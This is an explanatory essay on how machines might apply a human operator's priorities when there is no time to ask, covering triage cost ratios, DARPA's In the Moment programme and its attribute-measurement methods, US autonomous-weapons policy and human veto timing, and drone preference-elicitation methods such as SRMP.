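# Machines that apply an operator's preferences when there is no time to ask

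## When must a machine judge on an operator's behalf?

Some decisions cannot wait for the operator, the person responsible for them. A medic may have thirty casualties to treat at once, a drone may lose its radio link, and an intruder may damage a computer network before an analyst opens the alert. In war and cyber defence, an opponent also gains from delay. One proposal is to measure the operator's priorities beforehand and have a machine apply them when there is no time to ask. DARPA, the US defence research agency, took this up in its In the Moment programme. The proposal depends on separating a person's beliefs from their preferences.

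### Belief and preference in one decision

A medic examines a man pulled from a collapsed building. The man is talking, but his abdomen is tender and his pulse is a little fast. He needs treatment at once if he is bleeding internally, but if he is only bruised, the treatment will cause him pain and risk without helping him. The medic puts the chance of bleeding at 12%.

That figure is a belief about the facts. To decide what to do, she also needs a preference about how much worse it would be to leave a bleeding man untreated than to treat a bruised one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of emergency triage on this distinction between belief and preference. They point out that two clinicians may agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things because they weigh the two possible errors differently.

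The weighing comes down to one number, the cost ratio *r*: how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless treatment. Count a needless treatment as one unit of harm and write *p* for the probability of an emergency. Treating does harm only if there is no emergency, so its expected harm is 1 − *p*. Waiting does harm only if there is one, so its expected harm is *r* × *p*. Treating is the better choice when *r* × *p* is larger than 1 − *p*, which is the same as saying

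*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

At a 12% chance the expected harm of treating is 0.88, whoever decides. The expected harm of waiting depends on the medic:

| Cost ratio *r* | Treat when the chance exceeds | Expected harm of waiting at 12% | Choice at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.12 | Wait |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.60 | Wait |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.20 | Treat |
| 100 | 1.0% | 12.00 | Treat |

If two medics agree that the man has a 12% chance of a bleed, one who considers a missed bleed as bad as 10 needless treatments will treat him, and one who considers it as bad as 5 will not. The choice changes at a ratio of about 7.3. An ultrasound scan could settle a dispute about the 12% but not about the ratio, so a machine would have to take the ratio from the operator.

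By the same arithmetic, the machine sometimes doesn't need to know the operator's priorities. If the chance of bleeding were 60%, every medic who thinks a missed emergency is at least as bad as a needless treatment would act, so it would make no difference whose priorities the machine applied. If a hospital's medics all consider a missed emergency 5 to 10 times as bad as a needless treatment, they can disagree only about patients whose chance of an emergency is between 9.1% and 16.7%. For all other patients, the machine only needs to diagnose well.

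The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that the harm of a needless treatment is fixed, and both assumptions often fail in the field. Suppose the helicopter has one place left and a second casualty is waiting. Evacuating the first man needlessly may now kill the second, so the medic's ratio for the first man drops sharply, even though her values haven't changed. A machine that had stored the ratio as 10 would get this case wrong. It would need something closer to her utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is to her, so that it could recalculate the ratio for each case.

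A machine with no instructions about priorities still trades one kind of error against another. Yamin and colleagues re-examined an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released in early 2026. On the test's written cases, the service recognised about 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The researchers conclude that much of the failure came from an unstated preference against over-referral rather than from poor diagnosis. They asked several language models, including the small one that reportedly ran the service, only for the probability that each case was an emergency. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, every model ranked the emergency higher at least 95% of the time. Their case is good but incomplete, because they could not query the original service. It also caught fewer emergencies than the small model's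 probabilities would predict even at the same rate of false alarms, so some of the gap must have another cause.

### Why the operator may be out of reach

The most obvious reason for a machine to judge on an operator's behalf is lack of time, as in the last seconds of a missile's flight. A large number of decisions can also leave no time to ask, even when each would be easy on its own. A medic who can think properly about one casualty will give some no thought at all when there are thirty. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both problems in its special provision for defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, the attacker tries to send more threats than the defender can handle.

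When a drone's link breaks, its pilot may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the drone instructions. When a medic is too badly hurt to make decisions, another medic may be reachable by radio. A machine that applies the operator's preferences is only one of several remedies for these problems. A drone can sometimes circle until the link returns, and an overloaded operator can answer the three hardest of thirty questions if something sorts them from the rest. The case for letting a machine judge is strong only where waiting does real harm, no other qualified person can step in, and the right choice depends on priorities as well as facts.

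In some of these settings, an opponent wants the operator to be unavailable. A situation is adversarial when someone chooses their actions to make yours fail. An enemy air-defence crew watches its opponent and adapts, whereas internal bleeding does not adapt to what a medic does. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", and its list of causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. Jamming cuts the machine off from its operator. Decoys and spoofing give the machine false information, so that it applies the right priorities to a false picture. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that American officers describe combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. An opponent therefore has good reason to force the defender to make decisions faster than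 people can.

### Advising, acting unless vetoed, acting alone

The more a machine is allowed to do on its own, the more its copy of the operator's priorities matters. It may only advise, leaving the choice to a person. It may act unless a person vetoes the action in time. Or it may act alone, with nobody able to stop it.

The Department of Defense makes similar distinctions for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets and time its own shots, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but a person can intervene and end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. These categories don't match the three degrees exactly. For example, a homing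 missile that flies to its assigned target counts as semi-autonomous, although it doesn't advise anyone. People also use the terms loosely, and there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from that review if they select equipment, not people, as targets. American policy has thus long accepted that a person cannot pick each target in a narrow class of emergencies. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed drones, so a program that shuts down a hospital's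 server to stop an intrusion falls outside these rules no matter how much harm it does.

Most public statements by armed forces concern AI's advisory role. In the war with Iran, according to sources who spoke to Lyngaas, AI tools sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. "AI is not making lethal decisions," the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee. But weapons that act without a human decision are no longer hypothetical. The papers for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a September 2026 congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, include a *New York Times* report from August about a drone that killed three Ukrainians. According to the headline, the drone "was guided entirely by A.I."

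The veto is the least stable of these arrangements, because it works only if the operator has enough time to understand what the machine is about to do. If she has ten seconds to stop an action that takes two minutes to assess, she can only approve everything or block everything. The machine is then effectively acting alone, and its cost ratio determines the outcome. This is a reason to judge any such system by the time it actually gives the operator, and to test how closely its choices match hers before she gives up the right to approve each action.

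### Fixed rules and models of preference

Machines and people have long acted for absent superiors by following rules written in advance. Yamin and colleagues note that hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks deliberately accept false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies, so someone has already decided how to weigh one error against the other and written that decision into the protocol. For weapons, the edition of the Department of Defense directive that preceded the 2023 text required that if an unmanned platform lost communications, its semi-autonomous weapons must not engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

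Lawyers can read such a rule before anyone uses it, engineers can test it, and it applies equally to everyone subject to it. It can also forbid an action outright. An operator who wants an action ruled out whatever the stakes needs a rule, because a machine that only weighs harms against each other will take the action once the stakes on the other side are large enough, whatever finite weight she gives the harm.

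A rule cannot deal with a case that its writers did not foresee. The lost-link rule covers a drone that meets a new target, but not a rescue drone with enough battery left to help only one of two survivors. Rules written separately can also conflict. One may require the medic to evacuate the worst injured while another requires her to keep a seat free for staff, and neither includes the trade-off needed to choose between them. A single threshold also does not suit every place. A crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic, two examples from Yamin and colleagues, may reasonably want different balances between missed emergencies and needless referrals.

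A model of the operator's preferences is meant to fill that gap. It represents the operator's trade-offs, so a machine can apply them to combinations of circumstances that nobody wrote down. But it doesn't improve the machine's knowledge of the facts. A machine with a perfect copy of the medic's priorities can still kill the patient if it estimates a 12% risk as 2%. The model may also be wrong about choices unlike those used to measure the preferences. And it reproduces whatever preferences were measured, including any that the medic's hospital would never have written into a protocol.

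The two remedies work well together, with rules setting what the machine may never do and the preference model choosing among the remaining options. Under the current directive, for example, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or get more input from the operator. That rule is sound where stopping is safe, but for a ship under missile attack, stopping may be the worst option.

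### Machine speed and human checking

The US Air Force compared how fast machines and people plan in DASH 3, the third of its 2025 experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on "courses of action", which are plans for tasks such as striking a distant target or moving aircraft to other bases. According to DVIDS, the US military's own news service, the machines produced plans in under one minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Of the plans from the best machine systems, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

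These are the service's own figures and should be treated with caution. The 97% is for the best systems, while the 48% appears to cover human performance in general. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, gave both percentages without saying how many plans they were based on. He also called the machines "up to 90% faster", although a fall from 19 minutes to less than one is nearer 95%. Staff introduced the weather by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. One officer who took part described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", a useful base for people to build on. Even if the figures are considerably overstated, the machines were far faster, but the experiment scored whether plans would work, not whether the plan at the top of the list was the one a particular commander would have chosen.

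The more plans there are to compare, the more a machine must judge on an operator's behalf. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes another 2025 DASH experiment, in which two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need nearly 17 hours. In practice she will look at only the top few, so the weights used in the ranking largely determine the decision before she sees any options, even though the machine is officially only advising.

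Critics of military AI draw the opposite conclusion from the same speed. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at the September 2026 hearing said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The panel came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller research institutes. The DASH 3 results do not resolve this concern, because the headline figures cover only the time taken to make plans, not to check them. If checking a plan properly took only a quarter as long as making one by hand, it would still take nearly five minutes. The person would then be by far the slowest part of the system, and any commander in a hurry would be tempted to check less.

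Measuring priorities in advance answers part of this objection, because the operator can settle how the machine should weigh one harm against another while there is time to think. But a person can verify only on the day whether the building at these coordinates is a barracks or a school, and no record of the operator's preferences will catch a mistake about that. A moral objection would also remain even if the measurement were better. Experts whom Lyngaas cites hold that nobody should ever hand a machine the judgment of how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the commander still makes that judgment, only earlier. However, she would make it before she knew who was in the street, and it is doubtful that a weight chosen then is the same judgment.

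## How are an operator's priorities measured in advance?

A cost ratio settles only the trade-off between two kinds of error. A medic with thirty casualties faces others, such as whether to leave a dying man in order to save two who are less badly hurt, or whether to stay with a patient when there may be more casualties nearby. Research teams in DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) programme try to measure these wider priorities too.

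### The In the Moment programme

In its 2022 call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, DARPA asked for machines that can make decisions without human approval or supervision in fields where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer. It chose triage, the sorting of casualties by who should be treated first, as its example.

Developers normally grade a machine against answers that people agree on, such as what a photograph shows. Triage has no such answers, so DARPA (2022) adapted a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so developers compare a machine's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. They rate the machine as comparable to a human if its outlines fall within that range over many trials. ITM applies the same idea to priorities, but the analogy is imperfect because researchers can measure an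 outline directly, whereas they have to infer a medic's priorities from her choices.

The announcement describes two possible uses. A soldier with little medical training could rely on a machine modelled on a group of experienced medics, or the senior surgeon of a combat hospital, who is responsible for every decision there, could have a machine tuned to her alone. DARPA planned a phase for each use. The first would spend 24 months on aligning machines with a group, for triage in small units. The second would spend 18 months on aligning them with a single person, for mass casualties.

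According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), RTX BBN Technologies and Soar Technology (SoarTech) measure people's priorities, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the machines, and CACI runs the evaluations. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on policy and ethics. DARPA barred the evaluating team from also measuring priorities or building the machines, to prevent conflicts of interest. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security.

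### A changing list of attributes

DARPA calls a measurable tendency of this kind a key decision-maker attribute, and it left the measuring teams to propose their own attributes. The term's meaning has also changed. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), the programme's first manager, included expertise among the human characteristics that a machine might copy. A year later, DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* defined an attribute as something that shapes an expert's difficult decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". The newer definition separates what a medic knows from what she cares about more clearly, but it is still broader than preference because it also covers how much information she needs before she decides.

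The lists of attributes have changed several times. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used six: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes three lists that SoarTech used. The team began with denial of care, quality of life and mission, then ran a small internal test with maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values, and finally settled on quality of life and the number of lives saved. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation from the evaluation team by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, lists four more attributes. None of its authors works for SoarTech, so this set probably comes from BBN's side of the programme.

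| Attribute | What a high score means | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | The medic tries to save the most people, even at the expense of the worst injured | SoarTech |
| Quality of life | She favours patients likely to function well afterwards | SoarTech |
| Denial | She is willing to refuse or withdraw care | SoarTech, first study |
| Mission | She puts the success of the mission first | SoarTech, first study |
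| Merit focus | She ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened | Evaluation team |
| Affiliation focus | She ranks patients by how closely they belong to her own unit | Evaluation team |
| Personal safety | She protects herself when treating patients is dangerous | Evaluation team |
| Search or stay | She looks for more casualties rather than staying with the ones she has | Evaluation team |

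Some of these names don't match their definitions well. Cohn and colleagues call the first attribute "Volume of Life" in some places and "Value of Life" in others, but their definition fits only "Volume of Life". Merit focus is narrower than moral desert because its definition covers only a patient's responsibility for the situation. A machine that matches a medic on one list may therefore ignore what another list measures, even if both studies call it aligned. During its 2025 call for research, DARPA twice answered that there was no canonical set of attributes.

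### From an interview to a scored answer

Researchers need a candidate attribute before they can write questions about it. Hu and colleagues found theirs in earlier research and in interviews with triage experts, using cognitive task analysis, which breaks down how an expert reaches a decision. SoarTech chose its first attributes with a retired Army surgeon. It also gave participants standardised psychometric questionnaires to measure traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules.

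The questionnaires are an outside check on the triage scenarios. If people who score as rule-followers on an established test also follow rules in the scenarios, there is some reason to think the scenarios measure the same trait. Cohn and colleagues describe this comparison as the foundation of their method, but they report no correlations between the questionnaires and the scenario answers, so readers cannot tell how closely the two agree.

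The next step is to write probes, short scenarios with a forced choice. SoarTech's scenarios follow a combat medic through a series of events. A typical probe measuring the priority a participant gives to lives saved presents two casualties and five possible courses of action. Participants score high for treating the patient who can survive and low for treating the most critical one. They answer on a computer, under time pressure and with incomplete information, because DARPA wanted the scenarios to prompt the same mental process as a real emergency. DARPA also limited the teams to a few hundred questions for each field, so that a unit might one day tune its own machine before using it.

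*ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for comparing such machines, includes an example probe for moral desert. A thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. A medic who treats the thief first scores low for moral desert on this probe, and one who treats the other person first scores high. The machine under test later answers the same probes, so researchers can score it the same way.

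### Why SoarTech uses a distribution

After a set of probes, SoarTech has a list of the medic's scores for each attribute. It stores the whole distribution, meaning how often the scores fall at each level, rather than only their average. A medic who always takes a middle course can have the same average as one who swings between extremes, so a machine that copied only the average would treat them alike.

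SoarTech also had a practical reason for basing alignment scores on distributions. In its internal test, scores based on a single number mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of a possible 1, even for machines whose decisions the team had written to match the target. Scores based on distributions spread out more, which makes machines easier to tell apart but doesn't prove that the scores rank them correctly.

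A distribution needs more data than an average does. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. They used far fewer, and filled the gaps with a statistical method called kernel density estimation. This places a small bump over each observed score and adds the bumps together to make a smooth curve. With *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the height of the curve at any point *x* is

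*f*(*x*) = (1 / *nh*) × Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

where *K* is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and *h* sets its width. If a medic scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the curve also gives some probability to 0.8, which she never scored. That is a sensible guess if her tendency varies smoothly. The width matters a great deal when there are few scores. Narrow bumps turn every answer into a separate spike, and wide ones make all medics look alike.

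Smoothing cannot make up for having too few answers. Suppose each probe had only two options and a medic would pick the life-saving one half the time. The share observed would typically be off by about 8 percentage points with 40 probes, 14 with 12 probes and 20 with 6. After a trial with 32 medics, nurses, physicians and paramedics, SoarTech concluded that about 12 probes per attribute were too few for detailed profiles. The next study nevertheless cut each scenario to six probes, though it gave clearer information about the patients.

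### Comparing a person with a machine

To compare the medic's distribution *P* with the machine's distribution *Q*, SoarTech uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure from information theory. The calculation starts with the midpoint between them, *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2, and then averages how far each one lies from it:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

Each sum runs over all possible scores, and a score with zero probability adds nothing. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score that rises with agreement.

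The numbers in this example are invented. A medic answers many probes on lives saved, and each answer counts as low (0), middle (0.5) or high (1). Three machines answer the same probes.

| | Low | Middle | High | Average score | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Machine A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.009 |
| Machine B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.610 |
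| Machine C | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.249 |

For machine C, the midpoint is 20% low, 20% middle and 60% high. The medic's sum is 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.6), which is 0.166. The machine's sum is 0.332, and their average is 0.249. Machine B is the worst match of the three, because it always compromises and the medic rarely does. Its average score is exactly the same as hers, so a comparison of averages would have ranked it first.

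However, this method can miss disagreements on individual probes. A fourth machine could give a low answer wherever the medic gives a high one, and vice versa. Its distribution would also be 40%, 20% and 40%, so its divergence would be 0 and its alignment would look perfect, yet it would disagree with her on four probes out of five. In its announcement, DARPA asks for machines that show a person's attributes "in the same contexts". A divergence calculated over pooled answers doesn't measure this, so a case-by-case comparison is also needed.

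The result also depends on the score each answer receives. SoarTech first had experts assign the scores, but when the results for quality of life remained weak, it turned to what it calls population calibration. A larger group answered simple trade-off questions, which showed how much weight each person gave to quality of life, and then responded to the realistic scenarios. Their answers showed how often people who give it a particular weight choose each option. Suppose 60% of those who care strongly about quality of life evacuate the patient who will walk again, and 20% of the others do. If a new medic makes that choice, her odds of belonging to the first group triple.

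This is a better way to score answers because it replaces an expert's opinion about what a choice reveals with evidence from people who made that choice. Cohn and colleagues report that it gave more accurate profiles, citing the new scores' better predictions of participants' trust. But they applied it to answers they had already collected, so a new group of participants would be a fairer test. A score can also predict trust without predicting what a medic will choose.

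### How BBN's approach differs

Alice Leung, the lead researcher at RTX BBN, said that the team had to learn both how experts decide and how they judge whether to trust other people's decisions (Thropp, 2023, *RTX Division, DARPA Seek to Advance AI Decision-Making in Disaster Relief*). BBN is therefore interested in an attribute partly because people look for it in someone who might decide for them.

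Hu and colleagues, including Leung, adapted a method from moral psychology for the probes in their 2024 dataset. They labelled each answer in advance as high or low on an attribute, and a machine aligned with "high risk aversion" has to choose the answer with that label. This is simpler than SoarTech's approach and easier to check, but a high or low label does not distinguish a medic who leans slightly towards caution from one who always chooses it.

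The later evaluation by McVay and colleagues, again including Leung, gives more detail. Participants take an assessment that places them on four attributes, and the alignment score compares their decisions in it with the machine's. Some of the alignment targets combine all four attributes of a real participant. This approach appears to focus on where a person stands on several priorities at once, while SoarTech's focuses on how much that person varies within each one. The combination is probably more useful for a machine that must choose between a wounded comrade and a blameless stranger, but SoarTech's profile has the advantage of showing when a medic has no settled tendency for the machine to copy.

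### What the probes might be measuring instead

All of these methods assume that a probe reveals one attribute. Hu and colleagues designed each scenario to test a single attribute, yet they had to give some of the answers several labels. SoarTech's probe for lives saved has a similar problem. A medic may treat the most critical patient because she puts the worst injured first, because she was trained to, or because she believes that he will live. She gets the same low score in each case, but the last reason is a belief about the facts. A machine that copies the score will treat her optimism about one patient as a lasting priority.

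In SoarTech's 32-person trial, participants often didn't have a clear enough picture of the patients to apply their own strategies. The team then added an estimate of injury severity, calculated from each patient's vital signs. When everyone sees the same estimate, differences in their choices reflect their priorities more closely. But two medics can still disagree about how much they could do for a patient, so priorities don't account for all of the differences.

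Another assumption is that attributes are independent. Lives saved and quality of life often favour treating the same patient, because a lightly injured patient is more likely both to survive and to recover well. Treating him could raise a medic's score on both attributes even if she cares about only one. To separate the attributes, the writers need cases where they conflict, such as a patient who will survive with a severe disability.

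Separate profiles also leave out how priorities combine. Suppose a medic scores high on both merit and affiliation. Her profiles do not show whom she would treat if a soldier from her own unit caused the crash and the other casualty is an innocent stranger. DARPA's original design allowed for this by describing all the attributes in one shared distribution. But four attributes with only three levels each make 81 combinations, far too many to estimate from a dozen answers per attribute. Kitware lists conflicts between attributes among the problems remaining for the second phase.

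The list may also omit whatever drives the decision. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research which found that experts differ in how they assess a situation, what they choose and when they act. SoarTech's triage probes concentrate on the choice of a plan, so two medics with identical profiles could still behave quite differently. One might tag a patient and move on within seconds, while the other waits for a second blood pressure reading. With thirty casualties, that difference could lead to more deaths than a disagreement about quality of life.

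One way to estimate how much the list leaves out would be to compare the profile's predictions with the medic's own consistency. If she made the same choice 90% of the time when she saw a case again, but her profile predicted her choices only 70% of the time, the list would be missing something important. Cohn and colleagues report no such comparison.

According to the theory, an attribute can stay the same while behaviour changes. A medic who wants to save the most lives may begin with patients who have a good chance of survival and move to the critical ones once enough people are safe. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Unless researchers predict when she will switch, they can explain almost any pattern of choices as the same attribute in a new context.

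Unlike a cost ratio, an attribute score has no natural unit. A score of 0.8 on lives saved means only that a medic gave certain answers to certain probes, and she would have scored lower if the probes had included harder trade-offs. Calibration shows where she stands among other people, but not how many extra survivors would persuade her to leave a dying patient. A machine needs that threshold to apply her preferences when the numbers change.

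### Evidence for the measures themselves

SoarTech's first study tested whether the attributes could be used to distinguish people. Ten participants, a mix of medical professionals and laypeople, worked through three scenarios, and experts scored their answers on denial, quality of life and mission. The answers formed clusters, which Cohn and colleagues take as a sign of distinct decision-making styles. With so few participants, the result justifies more research but little else. Clusters can appear by chance in a small sample or reflect how the experts assigned the scores.

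BBN's side has some evidence from outside the questionnaire. McVay and colleagues report that the assessment predicted behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which participants treated patients and whom they evacuated. This is the right kind of test because participants were no longer choosing from a short list of answers. The presentation gives no effect sizes, though, so the strength of the prediction is unknown. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Leung, describe their work as a proof of concept in its title, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*.

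DARPA's preliminary target for the measuring teams was a correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second between the alignment score and people's ratings of trust. That suits a programme about delegation, but it does not directly test whether profiles predict choices. A team could reach the target with a profile that captured what people like to see in a decision-maker but missed much of what they do themselves.

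The basic hypothesis was still open in August 2025, more than two years after the teams began work. In *SBIR*, a call for small-business research to support ITM, DARPA asked applicants to validate that attributes are "identifiable and measurable" and that researchers can meaningfully link them to people's decisions.

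## How can a drone be given its operator's priorities?

A drone needs its operator's priorities in a form that ranks the actions open to it, such as landing or flying on when heavy rain starts. An attribute profile, which describes how a medic tends to decide, doesn't provide this ranking. The operator can supply her priorities before take-off by answering questions, or during the mission by marking a map as she learns more.

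Asking the operator for her priorities before take-off spares her questions when she is busiest. *Mixed Initiative Planning for a Fleet of Autonomous Robots* (Siboulet, 2026) describes missions in which one remote operator supervises a whole fleet, and unforeseen events and intermittent communications can overload her and delay decisions. If the drone asks during the flight instead, she can take account of things that nobody knew beforehand.

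### A decision engine set up before take-off

In *Integrating operators' preferences into decisions of unmanned aerial vehicles*, Khannoussi, Olteanu and colleagues designed a decision engine that learns the operator's priorities before the mission. They assume that a human pilot makes decisions in response to events rather than continuously, and their engine copies this with two layers.

Layer 1 monitors the flight and triggers layer 2 when something important happens, such as a breakdown, a new obstacle or a risk passing a set level. Layer 2 then chooses a high-level action, such as continuing, loitering, skipping a waypoint, returning to base or landing. A separate module plans a flight path for each action, because an action's safety can depend on the route. Layer 2 scores each action and its path on the energy left afterwards, the risk to the drone, the risk to people and buildings below,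 and the share of the mission completed.

Usually no action is best on all four criteria. Multi-criteria decision aiding is the study of how to help a person choose when criteria conflict like this. Some of its methods give every option a single number, much like a utility. Khannoussi and colleagues chose the Simple Ranking Method using Reference Profiles (SRMP), which works more like a weighted vote among the criteria, because an operator can check the reasons for its rankings. Each reference profile is a set of benchmark scores.

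SRMP represents the operator's preferences as a set of benchmarks, a weight for each criterion, and the order in which it applies the benchmarks. For each action, it adds up the weights of the criteria on which the action is at least as good as the first benchmark. The action with the highest total ranks first. If two actions tie, the method compares them using the next benchmark. If they tie on every benchmark, it treats the operator as indifferent between them.

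The researchers give an example with three actions and three equally weighted criteria. Their table swaps the two benchmarks, so the values below follow their calculation.

| | Risk | Energy left | Mission completed | Share of weight meeting lower benchmark | Share of weight meeting upper benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Low | 80% | 20% | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Loiter | High | 55% | 90% | 1 | 1/3 |
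| Skip a waypoint | Medium | 20% | 50% | 2/3 | 0 |
| *Lower benchmark* | High | 35% | 40% | | |
| *Upper benchmark* | Low | 70% | 80% | | |

This operator's model first compares the actions with the lower benchmark. Loitering meets it on all three criteria, so the drone loiters. Landing fails on mission progress and skipping a waypoint fails on energy, so those two are tied. Landing ranks above skipping because it meets the upper benchmark on two criteria, while skipping meets it on none. The operator can see from the table that the drone loiters because loitering is the only action without an unacceptable score.

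If the model checked the upper benchmark first, the drone would land. With the same facts and weights, the drone would act differently for an operator who looks for good results than for one who wants to avoid bad ones.

SRMP is easy to follow partly because it discards information. A drone with 36% of its energy left and one with 69% both pass the lower benchmark and fail the upper one, so SRMP treats their energy levels as equal. A drone with 34% fails both benchmarks. SRMP also has no ratio for trading energy against risk.

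Khannoussi and colleagues tested different priorities in a simulator. A drone modelled on the Watchkeeper, made by the defence company Thales, had to take photographs at nine waypoints, and the photographs failed at three. With 70% of the weight on mission progress and 10% on each of the other criteria, the drone loitered at all three to try again. With 25% on each criterion, it did not loiter at two of the three because the risk was too high.

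The first drone behaves this way because the other three criteria have only 30% of the weight between them. It therefore prefers any action that meets the mission benchmark, however dangerous, to any action that doesn't. The same would happen with any criterion that had more than half the weight. An operator who says that the mission matters most may not mean that it should override all the other criteria combined.

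### Choosing the next question

An operator could set the weights herself. *A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support* (2024) describes software that allows this when planning missions with several UAVs, or drones. The operator states in words how important each criterion is, the software ranks and filters the plans, and she makes the final choice. Khannoussi and colleagues consider setting weights directly too difficult for most people, because it requires a very good understanding of the model.

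An operator can give a drone her priorities by comparing pairs of actions it might have to choose between. For each pair, she says which action she prefers, or that she is indifferent. Each answer becomes a constraint in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for benchmarks, weights and an order that fit all her answers so far.

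Incremental elicitation uses the operator's earlier answers to choose a more informative question. If the current model already separates two actions at the first benchmark, asking her to compare them will probably only confirm the model. After a random first pair, the engine therefore looks for two actions that tie on every benchmark in the current model. If she prefers one of them, her answer rules out that model and every other model that ties them. If there is no such pair, the engine picks a pair that only the last benchmark can separate.

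To test this rule, the researchers replaced the operator with randomly generated SRMP models and tried to recover each model from its answers. They used Kendall's tau to compare how the learned and original models ranked 5,000 new actions. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. With three criteria and two benchmarks, the average tau reached 0.9 after about 48 answers, compared with about 72 with random questions. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.9 means the two rankings order 95% of pairs the same way.

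Cutting the questions by a third is useful, but 48 comparisons is still a long session, and the engine has four criteria, not three. The test was also easier than real use, because a simulated operator never contradicts herself and her preferences have exactly the form that the model assumes. If a real operator gave contradictory answers, there might be no set of benchmarks and weights that fitted them all. Khannoussi and colleagues had not yet tried the procedure on real operators.

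Later research deals with parts of this problem. SIPTA, the Society for Imprecise Probabilities, has published an account of a related approach, robust incremental elicitation, which asks few questions and offers strong guarantees but cannot handle people who are unsure what they prefer. The researchers propose an extension that represents this uncertainty. *A regret-based query selection strategy for the incremental elicitation* offers a better way to choose questions for SRMP, though it learns only the weights. The solver can also be too slow. According to *A metaheuristic for inferring a ranking model based on multiple reference profiles*, exact methods usually cannot handle realistic problems with many criteria and answers, but an evolutionary search can solve some of these.

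### Turning marks on a map into priorities

A rescuer's priorities depend heavily on the incident. *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a missing fly-fisherman whose car is at the southern trailhead. A rescuer may want the drone to follow streams in one search and cliffs in another, so the researchers built a system that takes her instructions at the start of a search and can accept more during it.

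The operator can name a priority, such as trails. She can also sketch an area and attach a phrase to it, such as "Search north of the Bridge", and mark points that the drone should visit or avoid.

The system divides the map into cells 100 metres across and describes each cell by its features. For trails, the feature is exp(−*d*/100), where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest trail, so it is 1 on the trail, 0.37 at 100 metres and 0.05 at 300. Roads, buildings, streams, water bodies and tree cover work the same way. Each phrase adds another feature, the probability that the phrase fits the cell. The value of sending the drone to a cell is then

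*r* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

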